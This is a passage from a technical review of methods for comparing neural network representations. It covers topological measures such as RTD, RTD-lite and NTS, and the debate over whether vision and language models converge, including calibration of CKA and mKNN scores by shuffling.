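Multi-scale CKA mostly stays close to ordinary CKA. This is expected, because the reported score is a weighted average of the ordinary score (two thirds) and the two-step score (one third).

Alternating diffusion produced the best results of any measure for BERT and SmolLM2 on SST-2. In Khandait and Gerken's appendix, with the same choice of layers for each model, it did worse than ordinary CKA for all three language models on MNLI, and much worse for ALBERT on SST-2. These appendix results don't support their view that the similar pattern in BERT and SmolLM2 is a sign of a genuine property of language transformers.

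The strongest result for alternating diffusion comes from a different benchmark, which uses 100 BERT models, one for each pairing of ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The benchmark tests whether a model's distance from the most accurate one predicts how much worse it does on unfamiliar data. On questions about antonyms, the rank correlation was 0.41 for alternating diffusion, 0.24 for Procrustes distance and 0.23 for CKA. On numerical questions, it was 0.20, 0.07 and 0.12 respectively. However, alternating diffusion uses all eight layers at once, while the benchmark scores the other measures one layer at a time and averages the correlations. Averaging the CKA scores over the layers before computing the correlation would show whether the improvement comes from the random walk or from using more layers.

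## Comparing connectivity across distance thresholds

A neighbour graph keeps a fixed number of edges per stimulus, and the result of a comparison can depend on that number. An alternative is to add edges one at a time, from shortest to longest, and record how the stimuli become connected. This approach comes from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data.

### Adding edges in order of length

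The one-unit layer with nine stimuli, at 0, 1 and 3, at 100, 101 and 103, and at 300, 301 and 303, gives a simple example. With no edges, every stimulus is its own connected component. As the distance threshold rises, an edge appears between every pair of stimuli closer than the threshold, and components merge:

| Threshold | What merges | Components left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first two stimuli of each group | 6 |
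| 2 | The third stimulus of each group joins the others | 3 |
| 97 | The first and second groups | 2 |
| 197 | The third group joins the rest | 1 |

This growing sequence of graphs is a filtration. At threshold 3, an edge appears between the first and third stimuli of each group, but they are already connected, so no components merge. Three components remain from threshold 2 to 97, which is good evidence of three clusters.

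Persistent homology records, for each feature in a filtration, the interval from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears. The features are components in dimension zero and loops in dimension one. All nine components appear at threshold 0. One disappears at each merge, which gives intervals of lengths 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 97 and 197, and the last component never disappears.

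The eight edges that cause these merges form the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges of least total length that connects all the stimuli. They contain no loop because each one joins two components that were separate until then. Their total length, 303, is minimal because any spanning tree that lacks one of them can swap it in without getting longer. When the missing edge appears, it is the shortest edge leaving one of the components it joins. In the other tree, the path between that edge's endpoints must leave the same component by an edge at least as long, which the missing edge can replace. Any two stimuli first become connected when the threshold reaches the length of the longest edge on the path between them in the minimum spanning tree.

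### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, use thresholds in a method that stays close to RSA. Topological RSA keeps every entry of the RDM but removes the differences among the smallest distances and among the largest. It transforms each distance $d$ as follows:

$$GT_{l,u}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & l<d<u\\[4pt] 1 & d\ge u\end{cases}$$

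Lin and Kriegeskorte first replace the distances with their ranks and set both thresholds as quantiles. With $l=0.40$ and $u=0.65$, a distance at the 30th percentile becomes 0, one at the 50th becomes 0.4, and one at the 80th becomes 1.

They expect small distances to be mostly measurement noise. Large distances may also be uninformative, because once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart makes little difference to what a brain or network can do with them. Unrelated things can also be separated along many directions in a high-dimensional space, so large distances may vary between individuals for no functional reason.

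At one limit of this family, where $l=0$ and $u$ is at its maximum, the method is equivalent to ordinary RSA with Spearman's correlation. The transform then preserves the order of the distances. The study compares matrices by Euclidean distance, but ranking gives every matrix the same set of values, so Euclidean distance orders the comparisons as correlation would. At the other limit, where $l$ approaches $u$, every entry becomes 0 or 1, and the matrix describes an unweighted graph that joins all pairs closer than the threshold. Unlike a k-nearest-neighbour graph, this graph can leave an isolated stimulus with no edges.

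A variant replaces each distance with the length of the shortest path through the graph. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrated the difference with 40 stimuli placed along a figure 8, which was either flat or bent. In some versions, they pulled the curve slightly apart where it crosses itself. The RDMs mostly reflected whether the 8 was flat or bent, while the path lengths mostly reflected whether it crossed itself, because a crossing provides a shortcut between many pairs of stimuli.

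The main test used fMRI data from 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. Lin and Kriegeskorte held out one person at a time and tried to identify each of that person's eight visual regions. They chose the region whose average matrix across the other people was closest. They sampled ten pairs of thresholds from each of five zones of the family:

| Zone | Region identification from fMRI |
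|---|---|
| Near ordinary RSA | No significant difference from the zone near a plain graph (P = 0.43) |
| Near a plain graph | No significant difference from the zone near RSA |
| Intermediate | No significant difference from either |
| Both thresholds low | Significantly worse than the three zones above |
| Both thresholds high | No significant difference from any other zone |

The best single setting was $l=0.40$ and $u=0.65$, though others did about as well. So the middle of the distance range is enough to identify a region across people, but knowing only which stimuli are very close is not. Sparse neighbour graphs may therefore discard too much information, at least with 62 stimuli and fMRI noise.

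The second test used ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, in place of people, and layers in place of regions. The copies were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. With little noise added to the distances, settings near RSA and settings near a plain graph identified layers about equally well. At a noise level of 0.2 or more, settings near RSA did better. Thresholds were meant to suppress noise, so this result weakens part of the case for them. The likely reason is that a small error in a distance close to a sharp threshold can make the thresholded value jump between 0 and 1.

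With the path-length variant, accuracy fell as $l$ rose, because more paths shrank to length zero, and it hardly depended on $u$.

Both tests require a match across individuals, so they also test robustness to individual differences. Topological RSA was only as robust as ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend it mainly for theories that predict which stimuli are neighbours but not their exact distances, and not as a general replacement for ordinary RSA.

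### Comparing shapes without pairing the stimuli

*The topology of representational geometry* (Brown and Farivar, 2025) criticizes topological RSA for never computing a topological description such as a list of intervals. Its example is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube. Flattening the torus into a ring removes the loop around the tube, but for 1,000 points, the RDMs before and after flattening had a Spearman correlation of 0.986.

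RSA is insensitive to this change because flattening removes only each point's height, which must be small compared with the width of the ring. Whether a loop that small matters depends on the noise and on what a later stage of processing reads out. Brown and Farivar give a reason to care about loops. The activity of rats' grid cells, which represent location, forms a torus, whereas the activity of orientation-selective cells in the primary visual cortex forms a single loop.

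Brown and Farivar propose comparing the intervals of two representations directly. This requires no pairing of stimuli, so it could in principle combine studies that used different images. But it discards useful information when the pairing is known. Swapping two groups of stimuli in the nine-stimulus layer, or swapping two stimuli within each group, leaves the full list of intervals unchanged because the stimuli occupy the same nine points.

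*TopoAlign* (2026) is part of a more visual line of work that compares representations using mapper graphs. The Mapper algorithm divides the stimuli into overlapping slices, clusters each slice, and connects clusters that share stimuli, so each node of the graph is a group of stimuli rather than a single stimulus.

### Representation Topology Divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, compare two filtrations while keeping the pairing. Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) first divides each network's distances by their 0.9 quantile, to put the two networks on a similar scale. It then builds a union graph, in which the distance between two stimuli is the smaller of their two normalised distances:

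$$m_{ij}=\min(w_{ij},\tilde w_{ij}).$$

At any threshold, the union graph contains every edge that either network has, so two groups of stimuli merge in it at the same threshold as in the first network or at a lower one. If the threshold is lower, edges from the second network joined the groups. RTD records the interval between the two thresholds and sums the lengths of all such intervals. It also counts loops that exist in one graph but not yet in the other.

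The result depends on which network is compared with the union graph, so the score is usually averaged over the two directions. Computing it is slow, and Klabunde and colleagues report suggested defaults of ten random samples of 500 stimuli each, with the score averaged over the samples.

Barannikov and colleagues found that RTD between trained networks correlated well with the disagreement between the networks' predictions. This would be valuable because it connects a difference in representation to a difference in behaviour. But *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, calls for more experiments on this relationship. The survey also describes a simpler check, in which the RTD between a VGG-11 or ResNet-20 network and its final version fell during training.

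### Reducing the divergence to two spanning trees

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, drop the loops and keep only the merges. The sum of the intervals then needs only two minimum spanning trees:

$$\mathrm{RTD\text{-}lite}(w,\tilde w)=\mathrm{MST}(w)-\mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w)),$$

where MST is the total length of the tree. This follows from another way to measure a tree. If $\kappa(t)$ is the number of components at threshold $t$, then

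$$\mathrm{MST}(w)=\int_0^{\infty}(\kappa_w(t)-1)\,dt ,$$

because each merge at threshold $t$ removes a component that had lasted from 0 to $t$. The difference between two trees is thus the number of extra components in the network compared with the union graph, added up over all thresholds.

Suppose the second and third groups in the nine-stimulus layer trade places. In the first network, the third group joins the others at 197. In the union graph it joins at 97, because that is its distance from the first group in the second network. The only interval runs from 97 to 197, a length of 100. Dividing by the 0.9 quantile, which is 300 in both networks, gives a score of 0.33.

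Normalisation can affect the result as much as connectivity does. Suppose one network arranges a, b, c and d as the corners of the square from the earlier examples, and the other places them along a straight line with neighbours √2 apart. All merges happen at √2 in both networks, and without normalisation RTD-lite is 0 in both directions. However, the 0.9 quantile of the six distances is 2 for the square and 3.54 for the line. Dividing by these quantiles reduces the gaps between neighbours to 0.71 in the square and 0.4 in the line. Comparing the square with the union graph now gives an RTD-lite of 0.92, and comparing the line with it gives 0, so the average is 0.46.

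Tulchinskii and colleagues tested RTD-lite by matching layers across ten All-CNN networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. RTD and RTD-lite both found the right layer 98% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA, a small advantage on a test that most reasonable measures pass. RTD-lite had a larger advantage over CKA in speed, taking 3.75 minutes on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images compared with CKA's 36. RTD ran out of memory on the same images.

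In a test on artificial data, Tulchinskii and colleagues compared one cloud of 300 points with versions split into two to twelve clusters around a circle. RTD rose with every added cluster, so its Kendall correlation with the number of clusters was 1. CKA's correlation was a weak 0.23. RTD-lite's was −1, meaning that its divergence fell with every added cluster. The researchers count this as capturing the change because the absolute correlation is high, but a user who did not know the answer in advance would conclude the opposite of what the test was designed to show. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that many clusters on a fixed circle come to resemble a single cluster again, which casts some doubt on the test's assumption that more clusters always mean less similarity.

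They also compared a Llama 2 model with its chat-tuned version, using the tokens of a text as the nodes. The divergence between the two models was similar for ordinary texts and dialogues up to about layer 15. The gap between texts and dialogues then widened, and it exceeded two standard deviations from layer 24. The texts averaged 320 tokens and the dialogues 181. RTD-lite is a sum over merges, so it tends to grow with the number of nodes, and the difference in length may explain some of the gap.

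### A symmetric version and a normalised score

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, set out in June 2026 to remove both the asymmetry and the dependence on sample size. (They are not the Wang and Hu of the 2018 study of matching groups of units.) Their symmetric divergence, SRTD, compares the union graph with an intersection graph, which uses the larger of each pair of distances and so joins two stimuli only when both networks do. In its fast form it is

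$$\mathrm{SRTD\text{-}lite}=\mathrm{MST}(\max(w,\tilde w))-\mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w)).$$

SRTD-lite stays the same when the two networks are swapped. When two groups trade places in the nine-stimulus layer, its value before normalisation is 303, the sum of 100 for the distance from the network to the union graph and 203 for the distance from the intersection graph to the network. Wang and Hu also state that SRTD-lite lies between these two parts, but it exceeds both because it is their sum and both are positive. Half the sum does lie between them.

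SRTD and SRTD-lite rose with the number of clusters in the artificial test, whereas RTD-lite fell. Both scores still have no upper limit, and a few long intervals can make up most of either one. Wang and Hu found one case, with sentences from the StereoSet collection, in which a single interval made up most of the score. Their more detailed examples are weaker evidence of this. For two related language models with a total divergence of 80, the three longest intervals add up to 1.76, or about 2%. But these intervals help explain a score because each one points to particular stimuli. One of the three joins two unrelated questions, about the bell-ringer of Notre Dame and about Leonardo DiCaprio, that both have the answer "I have no comment."

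For comparisons across settings, Wang and Hu propose Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS). It takes every pair of stimuli joined by an edge in either network's minimum spanning tree and computes a Spearman correlation over those pairs, using either their distances (NTS-E) or the thresholds at which they first become connected (NTS-M). NTS-E is therefore RSA on a small subset of pairs, at most 1,998 of 499,500 for 1,000 stimuli.

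NTS-E is the stricter of the two. Suppose the distances x–y, y–z and x–z are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 3 and 2 in the other. In both, x and y merge at 1 and z joins at 2, so NTS-M is 1, while NTS-E is 0.5. (The counterexample in the paper does not work, because its merges come in different orders, but the claim it was meant to support is correct.)

Wang and Hu compared ten small convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. NTS, CKA and RSA all gave high scores to nearby layers and lower scores to distant ones. SRTD-lite gave an irregular pattern, in which an early layer could appear closer to the last layer than a middle layer did. All the topological measures showed a sharp break at the end of the network that CKA and RSA did not show. Wang and Hu interpret this break as a change of function, from detecting local features to pooling them, but they did not test this interpretation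 independently of the similarity scores.

They also compared 17 language models on 1,000 questions and answers from TruthfulQA. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs without a Llama model, so it barely separated the model families, while NTS scores were more spread out. A DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen2.5-Math had a low CKA with the Qwen2.5 family but a high NTS-E.

The comparison may be unfair to CKA. Wang and Hu standardised every unit to the same variance before computing NTS. Without this step, NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models. Standardising also affects CKA and RSA because it changes the relative strength of units, as the example of tripling one unit of the square showed. Computing all the measures on standardised activations would show how much of the difference comes from the spanning trees.

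### Which differences each measure detects

The nine-stimulus layer helps to separate these methods. RSA here uses Spearman's correlation, and RTD-lite is 0 for identical representations, while the other scores are 1:

| Change in the copy | RSA | RTD-lite | NTS-E | NTS-M | mKNN, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second and third groups trade places | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The second and third stimuli in each group trade places | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |

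RTD-lite and RSA results agree about which change is larger, and NTS results agree with mKNN, although RTD-lite and NTS both use spanning trees. RTD-lite adds up edge lengths, so the few long edges between groups dominate the total. NTS uses ranks, which give every edge the same weight, so its result depends mostly on the short edges that make up most of a spanning tree.

Both are less sensitive than RSA to distances outside the trees. Straightening the square into a line leaves every merge at the same threshold but lowers RSA to 0.45. Wang and Hu give a similar example with a CKA of about 0.68 and an NTS of 1. In general, bending a chain of stimuli or moving whole clusters doesn't change the merges as long as no new shortcut appears. Such a change may still affect RTD-lite through its normalisation, as it did for the line. Topological RSA is instead insensitive to any reordering of distances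 that all stay below $l$ or all stay above $u$.

RTD is also sensitive to some changes that have little or no effect on RSA. Squaring all the distances preserves their order, so it has no effect on Spearman RSA, topological RSA or NTS, but it changes the lengths that RTD adds up. Similarly, suppose 1,000 stimuli form two distant clusters, and one stimulus moves to the midpoint between them. This changes only 999 of the 499,500 distances, or 0.2%, so RSA hardly changes. But the clusters now merge at half the original threshold, and RTD-lite before normalisation rises by about half the gap between them. This rise is useful if the stimulus really lies between two categories, because it shows that they are no longer separate, but it is misleading if the stimulus's position is a measurement error. The score alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

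## Do vision and language models converge? Neighbours against distances

Results from neighbour scores, CKA and spanning trees conflict on whether networks come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. The debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and training recovers the world that casts them.

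### The hypothesis and its evidence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which images and sentences record the same events without losing information. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish things that occur together from things that do not, and its inner products come to reflect how much more often two things co-occur than chance would predict. Because events co-occur equally often in images and sentences, a learner trained on either arrives at the same inner products, up to a constant, and the same distances, so RSA and CKA between the two would both be 1.

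The evidence from real models uses a weaker measure. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. Each image and its caption count as one stimulus, so the two response matrices have matching rows. For every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, they computed mKNN, the average share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, using ten neighbours per stimulus. They reported the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. More detailed captions also raised the scores.

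They also found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. This comparison is less convincing because most of the 78 were small networks trained on many different image collections, including synthetic ones. A weak model may differ from the others because of its unusual training images.

The highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap below 1 is noise or a real difference. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They then chose mKNN, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring long distances, but the main evidence for convergence therefore does not test the equality of distances that the theory predicts.

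### Why chance scores depend on width and depth

More capable models are usually wider and deeper, which can raise a similarity score even when the representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured this effect by shuffling one model's stimuli, so that each image was compared with a random caption. The average score after shuffling is the chance level.

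The chance level for mKNN does not depend on width. After shuffling, a stimulus's $k$ neighbours in one model are a random choice from the other $n-1$ stimuli, so on average $k^2/(n-1)$ of them are also its neighbours in the other model. Dividing by $k$ gives a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, which here is 10/1,023, or 0.0098. The top score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level.

The numerator of CKA sums the squared inner products between every tuning curve in one layer and every tuning curve in the other. With $n$ stimuli, two unrelated tuning curves have an expected squared correlation of $1/(n-1)$, because finite samples produce some correlation by chance. Two layers of $d$ uncorrelated units with equal variance have $d^2$ pairs of tuning curves, so the sum is about $d^2/n$. The denominator is about $d$, so the chance level is roughly $d/n$. When $d$ is not small compared with $n$, chance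 correlations within each layer also enlarge the denominator, and the chance level becomes about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 stimuli, that is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192.

Units in real networks are correlated, so their number overstates the problem. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level for any two layers:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

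where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a layer's principal components. The participation ratio PR is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $d$ if $d$ components have equal variance and 1 if a single component has all of it.

The square of four stimuli has two equal components, so the chance level of its CKA with itself is 2/3. Of its 24 possible labellings, eight preserve the shape and give a CKA of 1, and the other 16 give 0.5, which averages to 2/3. RSA gives 1 for the same eight labellings and −0.5 for the rest, so its average is 0. RSA's expected correlation under shuffling is zero at any width, because every pair of stimuli is equally likely to receive any of the distances. CKA's expected value is above zero because CKA also includes each stimulus's inner product with itself, and these entries stay on the diagonal when the labels are shuffled.

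Depth matters because the search for the best pair of layers covers more pairs in deeper networks. If scores vary independently and normally around a common mean, the largest of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, while the largest of 16,384, the number of layer pairs in two 128-layer networks, is about four above. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the best CKA between unrelated networks rises with the number of layers.

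With 1,024 stimuli, however, the standard deviation after shuffling is small. For unbiased CKA, which is corrected so that its chance level is zero, a formula from Shi and colleagues gives 0.0014, so even four standard deviations add less than 0.006. For ordinary CKA, the larger risk is that chance levels differ between layers and the search favours layers with high ones.

### Calibration by shuffling

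Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with one procedure:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the stimuli of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 500 times.
4. Sort the 501 maxima, including $T$, and take the 476th smallest as the threshold $\tau$, so that about 5% of the values lie above it.

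The calibrated score is

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

After calibration, a perfect match still scores 1, and any raw score at or below the threshold becomes 0. Calibration can reverse the ranking of two comparisons. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.33, while a raw score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25.

They applied this to the same 1,024 image-caption pairs, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 model pairs. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language models' ranking by capability:

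| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which stimuli are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since identical distances would imply identical neighbours.

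The Procrustes result comes from a subset of 48 model pairs, because repeating the calculation for every shuffle takes a lot of computation. On the same subset, linear CKA falls from 0.92 to 0.31, so the two measures behave alike.

All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, takes the study as a sign that the reported alignment may be partly spurious. That may be true of the rise in CKA with scale, but chance does not explain the agreement that remains after calibration.

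The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA is also surprising, because Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap. These results are compatible if CKA rises consistently but only slightly, since a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep.

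RSA is not in the table because Gröger and colleagues do not report a trend for it. They describe it as an exception, and their appendix shows that its chance level stays near zero at every width, as expected from the argument about shuffled distances. The objection about width therefore does not apply to RSA, although choosing the best of many layers can still inflate its scores. A calibrated RSA trend for these 204 pairs would have been a useful test, since it would cover all distances without the width problem.

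### Does calibration itself remove the trend?

The results for unbiased CKA suggest that width is only part of the explanation. This version has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, yet its raw scores correlate with capability at 0.65. The correlation disappears only when the maximum over layers is calibrated. Chance variation is normally small with 1,024 stimuli, so calibration should have changed these scores very little, unless some layers produce unusually extreme scores when shuffled.

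According to Shi and colleagues, calibrating the maximum is a problem for ordinary CKA because the highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, while another has a lower CKA but a chance level of 0.4. The maximum comes from the first pair and the threshold from the second, so the calibrated score is about 0.17. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.44. If larger models contain layers with many effective dimensions, their thresholds rise even if those layers are not part of the best match.

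In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this form of calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's own features, without comparing models. When they calibrated a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its sign. The shuffling procedure is still a valid test of whether two models are more similar than expected by chance, but these results make it unreliable for comparing the amount of similarity across model sizes. They also leave open whether models converge globally.

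mKNN does not have this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers and models.

### Neighbour identity and distance

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models that agree on neighbours agree on how close those neighbours are. They used CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each inner product with $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two stimuli. A small bandwidth $\sigma$ makes the kernel sensitive only to short distances. At $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near 0, and most model pairs did not score significantly above chance.

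This test may have had little to detect. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among these 1,024 images, the cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour averages 0.80 in the vision model DINOv2. For captions in OpenLLaMA, the average is 0.50. For response vectors of length 1, these cosines give squared distances of about 0.4 and 1.0. The kernel values are then about two billionths for DINOv2 and far smaller for OpenLLaMA, so both models' kernel matrices have ones on the diagonal and nearly zero everywhere else. Any two such matrices have a CKA near 1, whether or not the models' distances are similar.

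A better-controlled test came in September 2026 from You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They point out that the contrast between mKNN and CKA mixes two differences. mKNN is local and records only which stimuli are neighbours, while CKA covers all the stimuli and depends on numerical similarities. To separate scale from the use of distances, they add the missing combinations:

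| | Identity of the edges only | Identity and length |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | mKNN | Distance-weighted mKNN |
| **Global** | Spanning-tree overlap | Distance-weighted tree overlap |

Spanning-tree overlap is the share of edges that two minimum spanning trees have in common:

$$s_T=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

Unlike RTD-lite, this score ignores edge lengths. Shuffling turns each edge of one tree into a random pair of stimuli. The other tree contains $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so the chance of a match is $2/n$. For 1,024 stimuli, the chance level is 0.002, or about two shared edges out of 1,023.

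On the same 204 model pairs, calibrated tree overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods.

To bring in distance, they divide each model's distances by their 0.9 quantile and give every shared edge a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X(i,j)-\log \tilde d_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right).$$

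Here $\tau$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. If $r$ is the smaller of the two normalised distances divided by the larger, the weight is $r^{1/\tau}$. An edge with $r=0.9$ has a weight of 0.9 when $\tau=1$, 0.35 when $\tau=0.1$ and 0.00003 when $\tau=0.01$.

### How much of the weakening is built in?

Tightening the tolerance lowered the local and global scores by similar amounts. The table gives the average calibrated score as a share of the score without weights. Its last column shows a simple prediction for mKNN, explained below.

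| Tolerance | mKNN | Tree overlap | Predicted for mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 85.6% (fitted) |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.06% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller $\tau$ lowers the weight of every edge whose two lengths are not exactly equal. The prediction estimates this decline by assuming that the differences between log distances follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, which gives an average weight of $\tau/(\tau+\mu)$. The value at a tolerance of 1 gives $\mu=0.17$, a typical mismatch of roughly 17%. With that $\mu$, the prediction closely matches the rest of the column. The steep fall therefore adds little to the finding that shared neighbours differ in distance by about a sixth, which may seem a small difference between a network trained on images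 and one trained on text.

You and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have to fall, and rest their case on the trend with model size. They computed rank correlations between size and score within each model family, which would not change if a stricter tolerance merely shrank all the scores by the same factor. The average correlations were:

| Size that varies | Measure | No weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.0001 |
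|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | mKNN | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Tree overlap | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | mKNN | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Tree overlap | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.17 |

All four declines between tolerances of 1 and 0.0001 were statistically significant. The test reassigned the size labels within each family in every possible way, which accounts for the same models appearing in many comparisons.

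This rules out uniform shrinkage but not noise. At the strictest tolerance, so few edges count that the ranking of models depends largely on coincidence. Even with an mKNN of 0.16, two models share only about 1,600 of their 10,240 neighbour relations, and keeping 0.08% of those 1,600 leaves the equivalent of about one. The problem is worse for tree overlap because a tree has only 1,023 edges.

The results at a tolerance of 0.1 are more informative because many edges still contribute. At this tolerance, the trend with language-model size is much weaker than it is without weights, while the trend with vision-model size is only slightly weaker for mKNN and moderately weaker for tree overlap. So the evidence that larger models fail to converge on distances is fairly good for language models but weak for vision models.

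The scores also declined with cosines in place of distances, with distances adapted to the local shape of the data, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

### Is a spanning tree global?

Tree overlap correlates very highly with mKNN because both depend on nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree contains the edge from every stimulus to its nearest neighbour, provided that no two distances are equal. This is because the first edge to connect a stimulus to another, as the distance threshold rises, is the one to its nearest neighbour. These edges always make up at least half of the tree, and they made up about 88% of the edges that vision and language models shared.

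In the layer with nine stimuli in three groups, six of the eight tree edges join nearest neighbours, and the other two join different groups. Swapping the second and third groups changes both of the edges between groups, but the tree overlap is still 0.75, whereas Spearman RSA was 0.22. Tree overlap is global in that the tree connects all the stimuli, but most of its score can come from the closest pairs.

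So only the bridges can support the claim that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues found that models share more bridges than chance would predict, but could not show that the number grows with model size. You and colleagues are right that the original comparison confused scale with distance, but their global measure too closely resembles a count of nearest neighbours to show which of the two matters.

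Spearman RSA would fill the gap better, since it covers all the stimuli without needing exact distances or a tree. You et al. group RSA with measures of numerical geometry. RSA does take numerical distances as input, but the Spearman version compares only their ranks.

### Larger collections and the result for RSA

Ten neighbours among 1,024 stimuli are about the closest 1%, which is not a very local neighbourhood. In the caption collection, a stimulus's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mKNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 stimuli to 0.008 among 15 million. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

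Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change in scale, since ten neighbours cover shorter distances as a collection becomes denser. But scale alone does not explain the difference from models of the same kind, because pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Vision and language models seem to agree on which broad region a stimulus belongs to, but much less on its nearest neighbours.

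The trend with capability also depends on the size of the neighbourhood relative to the collection. Among one million stimuli, better language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but they did when the neighbourhood was enlarged to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment levelled off in recent ones when they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. When they used two benchmarks closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued for mKNN but not for calibrated RSA or CKA.

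They also report an RSA result, which the earlier studies lack. Using ImageNet photographs with detailed captions of up to 500 words, they compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between good vision models. Vision-language pairs reached 83% to 92% of the vision-vision level in CKA, but only 51% to 58% in Spearman RSA. Captions longer than about 100 to 250 words brought little improvement, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

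The two measures differ because CKA gives most weight to the largest principal components, and the models agree best on those. RSA was 0.75 with only the top three components of each representation and 0.55 with all of them. Models of the same kind order the smaller components consistently, so these components are not just noise.

Koepke and colleagues interpret the gap as disagreement about fine distinctions within categories, but one of their own results fits this poorly. RSA computed separately within each ImageNet class reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, a higher share than for all images together. Almost all pairs of images in a collection with 1,000 classes come from different classes, so the low overall RSA must largely reflect how the models arrange images across classes.

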